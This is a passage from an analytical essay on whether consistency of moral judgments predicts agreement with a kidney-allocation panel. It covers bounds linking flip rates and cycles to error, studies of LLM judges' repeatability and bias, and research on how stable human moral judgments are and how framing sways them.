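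Another reason not to carry the results over to values is that a formula can predict outcomes well without capturing what the people it replaces think is important. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a university admissions committee whose ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty members later gave the same students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity, instead of using the committee's weights, correlated 0.48. Such a formula is useful when the aim is to predict who will do well at university. In kidney allocation, however, the weights are the panel's values, so replacing them with equal weights would defeat the purpose.

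A defender of the third view can answer by using the judge's own settled verdicts as the outcome. If a panel member has a stable view about a pair and sometimes misses it through tiredness, a model that removes the random misses should come closer to that view. Builders could test this:

1. Collect quick verdicts from a member on several hundred pairs and fit a model to them.
2. Collect quick verdicts on 50 new pairs.
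3. Some weeks later, when the member has probably forgotten those verdicts, ask for a careful decision on the same 50 pairs, with time to read, discuss and reconsider.
4. Count how often the model matches the careful decision and how often the quick verdict does.

If the quick verdicts matched the careful ones on 40 of the 50 pairs and the model matched them on 45, there would be good reason to think that the model represented the member better than the member's own quick answers did. The test would not show that the careful decisions were morally right, but the third view does not depend on their being right. It does assume that people have settled views and that a simple formula can express them.

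### Exceptions that the judge meant

Interviews about kidney decisions cast doubt on both assumptions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked which facts about patients should matter, then had each person choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain the choices aloud. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

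Several people counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences. Two thought that children should count only if the children or the patient were young. One gave more weight to waiting time in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. In a linear model, each feature's weight stays the same whatever the other features are.

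Three people treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter. One explained that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether a patient has one child or two. A simple calculation shows what a linear model does with such a rule. Suppose equal numbers of patients have 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents, and the judge gives one point to anyone who has any. The best-fitting line is

predicted points = 0.3 + 0.3 × dependents.

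The judge sees no difference between one dependent and three, but the model gives the patient with three an extra 0.6 points. The judge sees a full point of difference between none and one, which the model shrinks to 0.3. The judge applies the same rule every time, yet the correlation between the judge's points and the model's is only 0.77, close to the average R_s of 0.80 that Karelaia and Hogarth report. R_s is called consistency, but a low value may mean either that the judge is inconsistent or that the judge consistently follows a nonlinear rule. Replacing this judge with a linear model would remove no errors and would introduce new ones.

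The interviews also show that people can reach the same verdict by different rules. In a pair much like A and B, 14 of the 20 people chose the patient who would gain five more years over the one who had waited two years longer. One did so because they put years gained first and thought waiting time did not matter in that pair. Another thought waiting time was relevant but dismissed a two-year difference as small. A third counted three advantages against two. If the other patient had waited ten years longer, the first person's reasoning would still lead to the same choice, but the second person's might not. A model fitted to a few such verdicts could easily fail to distinguish these two people's rules.

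However, people may describe their thinking as more complicated than it is. Psychologists believed that reading the personality questionnaire in Goldberg's study required an eye for patterns across its scales, yet linear models of their judgments did slightly better than they did. Goldberg also describes an experiment in which people learned a deliberately non-linear rule. One participant's judgments reached an accuracy of 0.84, and a linear model of those judgments reached 0.89. Keswani and colleagues had only three choices from each person, so they could not test whether the rules people described would predict their decisions better than a weighted sum.

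This argument is convincing for diagnosis because outcomes show that leaving out the exceptions did little harm, but no outcome can show this for kidney allocation. If a panel member believes that dependents should count only when they are young, a model that ignores this might still match most of the member's verdicts but would treat some patients in a way the member considers unfair.

A bootstrapping model can be nonlinear. A decision tree, like the one Dickerson and colleagues fitted to kidney decisions, can represent thresholds. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights, for instance by using a person's stated rules where those settle the matter and a weighted sum otherwise. They want models to keep the rules people have thought about and drop the noise in how people apply them.

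A more flexible model can also learn slips as if they were rules. In a single case, a deliberate exception and a slip look the same. Suppose a member nearly always favours the patient who would gain more years but goes the other way in 12 of 300 pairs. If the patient who would gain fewer years had young children in all 12 of those pairs and in none of the other 288, the member is probably following a rule. If the 12 pairs have nothing in common, and the member reverses most of the verdicts when asked again, they are probably slips. The builders can guess from the pattern, but they need the member to confirm the guess, particularly when there are only one or two such cases.

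Interviewing people can also change their judgments. Four of the 20 people changed their minds during the interview about whether some feature mattered. Keswani and colleagues interpret such changes as learning, since some people had not yet formed stable preferences. One person first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, but began to use them while comparing two patients, as a sign of how good each patient's life would be. A model fitted to this person's verdicts from before and after the change would give working hours an intermediate weight, which the person did not endorse at either point.

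## Whether consistency predicts agreement

Consistency checks need no human judges, so if a high consistency score predicted high agreement with a kidney panel, builders could rely mostly on those checks. Part of the question can be settled by logic alone, at least for a panel whose own verdicts are stable. The rest depends on experiments, which have produced conflicting results.

### What logic guarantees

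Suppose the panel has one settled verdict on each pair of patients, whatever the wording of the question. The system answers each pair under two wordings, and f is its flip rate. Every pair then belongs to one of three groups:

- The two answers differ. With only two patients to choose from, exactly one answer is wrong.
- The answers match and both are right.
- The answers match and both are wrong. Call the share of such pairs w.

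Half of the answers in the first group are wrong, none in the second and all in the third. Over all the answers, therefore,

average error = f/2 + w.

Since w cannot be negative, the average error is at least f/2, which is the limit already given for a moderately incoherent system. This limit applies to the average over the two wordings, so a system that flips on 20% of pairs could make no errors on one wording and be wrong on 20% of pairs with the other.

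A similar bound holds for chains. Suppose a builder asks the system about every pair among n patients, and the panel ranks all n without ties. Let c be the share of triples in which the system's answers form a cycle.

1. No ranking fits all three answers in a cycle, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. The number of cycles is c times the number of triples, or c × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.
3. One wrong answer can produce several cycles, but each pair belongs to only n − 2 triples, one for each remaining patient. The number of wrong answers is therefore at least the number of cycles divided by n − 2, which is c × n(n − 1)/6.
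4. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of pairs gives an error of at least c/3.

With ten patients, 12 cycles among the 120 triples would make c 10%. Each pair belongs to eight triples, so one wrong answer could produce at most eight cycles, and at least two of the 45 answers must be wrong. The bound is often far below the real error. Coin tossing produces cycles in 25% of triples, which gives a bound of only about 8%, although a coin is wrong half the time.

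Perfect consistency does not guarantee any agreement with the panel. When f is zero, the average error equals w, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A system that reversed the panel's ranking would never flip or produce a cycle, but it would be wrong about every pair. Any tendency for consistent systems to agree with their judges must therefore come from how people build real systems.

### Evidence that better models are more consistent

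The best evidence for a link comes from model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced Sage, a test of model judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six candidate answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The model judge compares every pair in both orders and may declare a tie. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if it prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Sage then calculates two scores for each question:

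- Intra-pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs on which yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ. It is a flip rate that also counts changes to or from a tie.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Correct verdicts would all fit one ranking, so the number of wrong verdicts must be at least the smallest number that would have to change to make them all fit. Feng, Wang and colleagues use this argument, which is related to the two proofs above, to justify treating the second score as a proxy for accuracy.

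They then compared thirteen models' inconsistency with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one written to look attractive, the correlations were 0.80 for instability and 0.79 for order violation. On RewardBench2 they were 0.89 and 0.88. A full run of Sage costs less than $7 with a cheap model, while the researchers estimate that people would need about 100 days and $82,000 to make the same number of comparisons. Such a cheap proxy would be very useful if it also worked for value judgments.

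The two scores are not very independent evidence. Each flip requires at least one of two verdicts to change, so the second score must be at least 15 times the first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the set with easily distinguished answers, that minimum is 15 × 0.072 = 1.08, and the reported score is 1.09. For Claude 3 Haiku, the least consistent model on that set, the minimum is 4.19 and the score is 4.43. The second score therefore adds little to the first, and Sage provides little evidence about whether cycles in particular predict errors.

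The thirteen models also differ widely in ability, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, so many measures of quality will rise together. Consistency is less convincing for choosing between particular models. GPT-5-Chat came seventh on the easier set, behind Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar link in an older study of forecasting, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, though the strength of the link varied greatly between checks. They asked models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, for the probabilities of future events. They measured inaccuracy by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's conflicting forecasts. The table shows how closely the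 two measures tracked each other across models for four of the ten checks.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The checks in the first two rows have no obvious equivalent for a kidney allocation system that only names a patient. The rewording and negation checks do have equivalents, but on the news questions, models' consistency under rewording barely predicted their forecasting accuracy, and models that did worse on the negation check tended to forecast slightly better.

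Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to general ability, since more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also checked how well errors on a general-knowledge exam predicted forecasting accuracy. The exam's correlations were 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, a little lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten consistency checks combined. Consistency may therefore provide some information that a simple measure of ability does not provide, but the researchers tested too few models for such small differences to be reliable.

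### Stable wrong answers

A builder can also use consistency to decide which of a system's answers to trust. If the system gives the kidney to patient A in 49 of 50 answers, the builder might assume the panel would choose A too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea on questions with known answers. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

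Ding measured how often the 50 answers matched the most common one, and whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. High agreement among a model's answers is therefore some evidence that the most common answer is correct, but it is far from conclusive.

On GPQA, the largest model's answers matched its most common answer 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the mid-sized model, but its most common answer was correct on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for the mid-sized model. Even when at least 80% of the largest model's answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. These models are old, and Ding ran only a small check on newer ones. In that check, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but answered slightly fewer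 of the 48 questions correctly, though the difference was too small to rank them by accuracy.

Wrong answers can be stable because a model often tends to give a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate which wrong answers a model tended to give, then simulated independent answers with the same tendencies. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when the most common answer was wrong. On the mathematics questions, which allow many more answers, it reproduced 59% to 78%. Repeating a question therefore mostly reveals the same tendency. A kidney allocation system that gives too much weight to youth would repeat that mistake in every run, and the repetition would look like confidence.

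Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the GPQA questions that Ding compared, and they gave the same wrong answer on ten of them. Based on their general preferences among the answer letters, they would have been expected to match on only 31% of the 15, or about five. If a builder asks a second model to confirm a kidney verdict, it may agree because it has the same bias as the first.

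Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also found stable bias in model judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, with the models' randomness set to zero. Two models scored above 0.95 for repeatability but were strongly biased by position: Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988). Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the response that came first. It was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini.

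If a model judge never declares a tie, a verdict that stays the same when the order is reversed gives each position one win, so only flips can put one position ahead. A bias of 0.192 therefore requires flips on at least 2 × 0.192 = 38% of pairs. By the f/2 bound, at least 19% of the judge's answers are then wrong. The test did allow ties, so the real figures may be lower. Still, anyone who only repeated the questions would have chosen Qwen as the most reliable model in the study.

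Other comparisons with people also show high repeatability alongside modest agreement:

- In Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of 300 responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, so the more repeatable model agreed with people less. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low figures, because their scores correlated at 0.967 with one another.
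- *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports kappas of 0.886 to 0.969 between a model's own repeated grades, but 0.56 to 0.75 between models and human graders. Combining several grades from one model brought no meaningful improvement.
- *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model judge mark passages in stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the overlap between its own runs was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its exact overlap with human markings was 0.08. This is weaker evidence, because the people also disagreed with one another much more than the model disagreed with itself.

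### Making a system more consistent

A builder who finds that a kidney system often flips will probably try to fix it. The formula for average error shows when this helps. Suppose training lowers the flip rate by an amount d, and a share q of the repaired pairs now get the right answer under both wordings. The others get the wrong answer under both. If nothing else changes,

change in average error = d × (1/2 − q).

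Agreement improves only if the system gives the panel's verdict on more than half of the pairs that training makes consistent. If the system had been alternating between the right answer and a biased one, training might strengthen either.

The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows that consistency can rise without better judgment. They gave the small Gemma 4 model a set of dilemmas from classic novels, such as a conflict between two duties in *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, judged them in pairs itself, and learned to write more like the winners. The training rewarded good arguments rather than consistent verdicts, but it also made the model more decisive. It more than halved the model's order flips on ambiguous moral scenarios and cut hedged replies to people seeking advice from 25.5% to 6.2%.

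The model's accuracy on fables fell by about three points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8), which is unlikely to be chance. On advice posts, the model accepted the writer's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). It sided with the narrator almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%).

The researchers treat siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also a kind of inconsistency. The model sided with whichever party told the story, so its two verdicts on the same dispute conflicted. Training more than halved one kind of flip and left another almost unchanged. Similarly, a kidney allocation system could stop being influenced by the order of the patients but still favour whichever patient's family wrote the letter.

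De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got a similar effect with an even simpler method, putting four randomly chosen examples in the original, untrained model's prompt. Order flips fell to 4.3%, but the model sided with the narrator slightly more often, in 48.8% of cases. Four carefully chosen examples reduced flips to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. They also made the model accept the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts. Since randomly chosen examples could produce much of the gain in consistency, the gain is poor evidence of better moral judgment.

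The fable result does not directly show which way the repaired flips went, because the fables were a separate test and the ambiguous scenarios had no agreed answers. Even if those scenarios had answers, the 7.7-point fall in the flip rate means, by the formula above, that the repairs could have changed accuracy on them by at most about 3.9 points in either direction.

The same training made the model flip more often when it compared written arguments. The share of the 15,000 pairs it left unresolved, counting both flips and ties, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On the 6,433 pairs that both versions resolved, agreement with crowd ratings was practically the same, at 82.4% before training and 82.2% after.

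The extra flips still came with a loss of agreement with people, as the f/2 bound would suggest, although accuracy on the remaining pairs barely changed. The reported percentages imply that the original model had agreed with people on about 71% of the pairs that it resolved but the trained version did not. These pairs were harder than the rest, but 71% is still much better than the 50% that a flip scores on average.

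Builders can also repair inconsistent answers after the model has given them. Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. For each of 30 news articles, they had four models compare every pair of summaries written by eight systems. They then removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, and checked whether this brought the ranking of the eight systems closer to the ranking from human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

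| Model judge | Triples in cycles | τ from counting wins | τ after removing cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Eight systems make 28 pairs, so a change of 0.071 in τ means that one pair changed order. Removing cycles made Llama's ranking agree with people on one more pair and GPT-4o-mini's on one fewer, and changed nothing for the other two models. Gupta and Kumar conclude that removing cycles can have little effect when they are this rare. The c/3 bound supports this conclusion, because even 4.1% of triples in cycles proves an error of only 1.4%. Mistral's ranking disagreed with people on 13 of the 28 pairs, almost as many as a random ranking would, and nearly all of that disagreement was transitive.

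Repairing a cycle can also reverse a correct verdict. Reversing any one of its three verdicts removes the cycle, but if only one verdict is wrong, reversing either of the others leaves the system with two wrong verdicts. The cycle alone doesn't indicate which verdict to reverse. Comparisons with other patients might help, but only if the system's errors aren't all in the same direction.

Training for consistency involves the same choice. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chatbot's replies broke any of 57 rules, first with all the rules together and then one rule at a time. The verdict on the full set conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 40% to 80% of 500 scenarios, depending on the model. Usually this was because the models were more lenient when they had all the rules. For example,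 Claude Haiku 5.5 found that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the full set.

Liao and colleagues trained one model to make its verdicts on the full set match its separate verdicts. They call training in the opposite direction "equally valid" and want developers to be open about which they choose. Either direction can make a model consistent, but the resulting models would disagree about the melatonin advice. If a kidney system's verdict depended on whether it considered the panel's guidelines together or separately, its builders would have to ask which verdict the panel intended.

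In an earlier example from forecasting, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make related probabilities consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the rewording and negation checks perfectly but would be useless.

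### General ability and the choice of standard

These findings are compatible if general ability causes much of the correlation across models. A more capable model interprets the question better, so it makes fewer mistakes and is less affected by the order of the options. Consistency is then a result of ability, and training a model to be more consistent need not make it more capable. Sage's correlations can therefore be high even while one model becomes more consistent and less accurate. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies compared models of equal ability that differed only in consistency.

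It also matters what the researchers counted as a right answer. Some compared models with people's opinions and others with fixed answers:

| Study | Consistency check | Standard for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, Wang and colleagues | Reversed order, rankings | Fixed: labels of the better or correct response |
| Paleka and colleagues | Ten rules of probability | Fixed: what happened |
| Ding | Repetition | Fixed: answer keys |
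| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, fables | Reversed order | Fixed: the moral of each fable |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, arguments | Reversed order | People: crowd ratings |
| Norman and colleagues | Repetition, reversed order | Both: expert preferences and objective correctness |
| Tiwari | Repetition | People: nine raters |
| Gupta and Kumar | Cycles | People: ratings of summaries |

The two studies that found strong correlations across models both judged the models against fixed answers. People labelled the responses in LLMBar, but they were asked to identify the correct one, not to say what they valued. If ability explains the correlation, it should be weaker when the standard is human preference, because a more capable model is not necessarily much closer to people's preferences.

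The data from Norman and colleagues fit this prediction. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot replies. A calculation from their published figures for all 21 models gives a rank correlation between low position bias and high kappa of about 0.61 on JudgeBench but only about 0.15 on MT-Bench, even though the researchers measured the bias on MT-Bench.

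With 21 models, a correlation of 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero. The models' kappas on MT-Bench are also close together, which makes their order unreliable and could hide a modest relationship. Still, this is the closest available comparison of the two standards on the same models. It suggests that builders should not assume Sage's correlations will hold for a kidney panel. Preferences about chatbot replies are also only a rough substitute for judgments about who should get a transplant.

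The builders of a kidney system could test directly whether greater consistency brings more agreement with the panel, without asking the panel to judge thousands of cases. They would train the system to be more consistent, collect 100 pairs on which it used to flip and no longer does, and ask the panel for its verdicts. If the system now matched the panel on 65 of those pairs, the training would probably have brought it closer to the panel. If it matched on 35, the training would have made it consistently wrong more often than consistently right. The builders would also need to check some pairs on which the system had never flipped, because training can change those answers too.

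## How consistent the human judges are

The limits that flips and cycles place on a system's accuracy hold only if the panel has one settled verdict on each pair of patients. Real judges often lack one. When two verdicts from a panel conflict, the cause may be any of three things that people tend to lump together as "inconsistency" or "noise":

- One judge varies over time. A member gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday, although the question is the same.
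- One judge responds to wording or order. A member chooses A on reading that the transplant has a 90% chance of success, but B on reading that it has a 10% chance of failure. If the change is predictable, it is a framing effect.
- Judges disagree with each other. Every member gives the same answer each time, but the members' answers differ.

Asking a judge again can average out their variation over time, but it doesn't remove a framing effect if the wording stays the same, or resolve a real disagreement between members.

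### The same kidney pairs over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, recruiting 30 people for one and 82 for the other. Each person had up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each session. The same six pairs appeared once per session in the smaller study and twice per session in the larger. The researchers analysed only the people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

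Their measure, response stability, is the share of times a person gives their most common answer. Someone who picks A in eight of ten repetitions is 80% stable. The measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, so a score of 60% is very poor.

These are the results for the larger study:

| Pair | How the answers split | Average stability |
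|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | At least 99% for one patient | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Patients A and B | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Second divided pair | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Third divided pair | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

In the smaller study, only one pair divided people much, and stability there was 89.7%. People therefore departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time on divided pairs and at most 1% of the time on the larger study's easy ones. (The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%, a wider range than the one in its tables.) Individual stability on the divided pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

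A departure rate of 14% understates how often two answers from one person will conflict. By the same calculation as for the 90% system, someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time gives two different answers 18% of the time. For patients A and B, the reported average and spread of stability imply that two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time. Two answers from different people differ about 47% of the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37). People agreed with themselves far more than with each other on this pair, but 20% is a high rate of disagreement with oneself when deciding who gets a kidney.

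Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. After each choice in the larger study, people saw a window for confirming the patient they had picked, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer than the others. On the second divided pair, for example, they took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and answers to it were still 99% stable.

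The best predictor of stability was the gap between the two patients' scores. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. People's answers were less stable when the scores were close, and on the divided pairs the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43. This relationship may be partly circular, since the answers to the repeated pairs helped to determine the weights.

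The researchers also shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right, so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. Some of the inconsistency in these figures could therefore be order effects, which would have appeared even if the pairs had been repeated within a minute, rather than changes in judgment over time.

### Changing answers and changing rules

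A judge can apply the same rule throughout but waver on close calls, or can start to apply a different rule. To check whether people changed rules, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people.

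The researchers find the small gap surprising, but it comes from an uneven comparison, so it doesn't establish that people are barely more like themselves than like strangers. Each same-person model learned from one session of at most 60 answers, whereas the models of different people learned from all their sessions. An artificial judge that followed a fixed rule without error reached only 88.6% on the same-person test. So more than half of the apparent change within a person came from the difficulty of learning a rule from so few answers.

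In a much larger later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge kidney pairs in up to five sessions, again with 60 pairs per session and six that were repeated twice in each session. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who come back for repeated surveys may well be more careful than those who drop out.

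On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable on the two pairs where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The researchers avoided the earlier study's circularity by estimating each person's weights from the pairs that were not repeated, and they still found that people were less stable on close calls. Lower stability was also associated with using many features and with taking longer to answer. Models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

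Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 people at the median by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and, separately, by how well the models from their successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on few features at first and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more features and also narrowed them down |
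| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features but changed the weights |

The labels are relative, because a split at the median puts about half of any group on the "unstable" side, however steady its members are. The second measure adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so people who completed more sessions could have scored higher for that reason alone.

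The groups still differed in how well software could predict their answers. Personal models, each trained on one person's answers, were tested on answers from that person that they had not seen. Their error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only five points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did. In three of four tests, the personal models' errors for the least stable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

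The least stable people had not necessarily changed their values. They used more features than anyone else, which makes a person harder to model from a few hundred answers even if that person always answers consistently. Some of the answers in the test also departed from the person's usual choice, and no model could be expected to predict those.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Kidney choices are not unusual in this respect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone could cause one death to save several other people. In one, a person at a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and answered again six to eight days later. The dilemmas came in the same order both times, with only the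 characters' names changed, so the study measures change over time more cleanly than the kidney studies do.

On the average dilemma, 14% of the 288 people analysed crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two weeks, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the one about poisonous gas. Reversals were rarely slight, covering 3.6 points of the scale on average. 46% of people never reversed, and most of the others did so on only one or two dilemmas.

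The correlation between the two weeks' ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study that described people's judgments as highly consistent. A correlation of that size is evidently compatible with one person in seven changing sides on a typical dilemma.

Philosophers would not worry about these reversals if people had reconsidered and found better reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third week and concluded that reasons explained few of the changes. People who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness only weakly predicted who would change.

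Their third piece of evidence is weaker. They argue that a reasoned change should last, and report that the odds of a reversal in the third week were nearly five times as high for judgments that had already reversed once. About 12% of all judgments reversed that week. Together, these figures imply that roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another, so most seem to have lasted at least one more week. That fits a mixture of wavering and real changes of mind, but it doesn't settle which changes a system should follow.

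### Wording and order

Many experiments on wording concern valence. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, explain this as describing options by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as lives lost. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether training protects judges from being swayed by such wording. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics.

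In one of their problems, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save exactly 200. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people being saved and 79% when they read about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

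Each philosopher's first answer was to only one version, so the experiment did not directly show anyone changing sides. But because the versions were assigned at random, the 47-point gap means that roughly 47% of the philosophers, or more, would have answered differently with the other wording.

The order of questions also affected participants' judgments. They judged a man who diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five, and a man who stops the boxcar by pushing someone in front of it. When the diversion came first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% when the push came first. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these problems, were about as susceptible as everyone else. Asking people to consider other ways of describing the case and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effects.

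One possible defence is that people reasonably read the numbers as minimums. "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which makes the safe option better than it looks, while "600 people will die" might mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same pattern on the second problem of the pair, which used the opposite wording, but answers there moved closer to an even split. Experts would also probably know that the numbers were meant exactly.

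The order of the cases changed verdicts on them more dependably than it changed support for general principles. In an earlier study, it had shifted philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect by 16 points. The doctrine holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The shift did not reappear in the later study, where support was 59% after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

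Other framing effects are less robust. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five of these effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The only one that had a statistically significant effect on the philosophers was whether a choice between a safe and a risky option was described in terms of saving or dying. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Neither group showed a difference between judging their own acts and judging other people's, which earlier work had reported in philosophers. Across all five effects, the philosophers were swayed slightly less than the laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

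Framing is also different from priming, in which a barely noticeable cue such as a smell is thought to shift a moral judgment. According to a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, researchers once treated both as evidence that almost anything could sway people's judgments. Many priming results have since failed to replicate, while framing results have held up well. Members of a kidney panel are therefore more likely to be influenced by how a form describes a patient's chances than by the state of the meeting room.

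The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly, so it does not undermine people's moral beliefs. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) rejects his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if they were right. The second point is persuasive for a kidney panel. A small effect of wording would probably not change the panel's verdicts on easy pairs but would decide some of the close ones, where its verdicts are most informative.

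### Evidence that people's trade-offs are coherent

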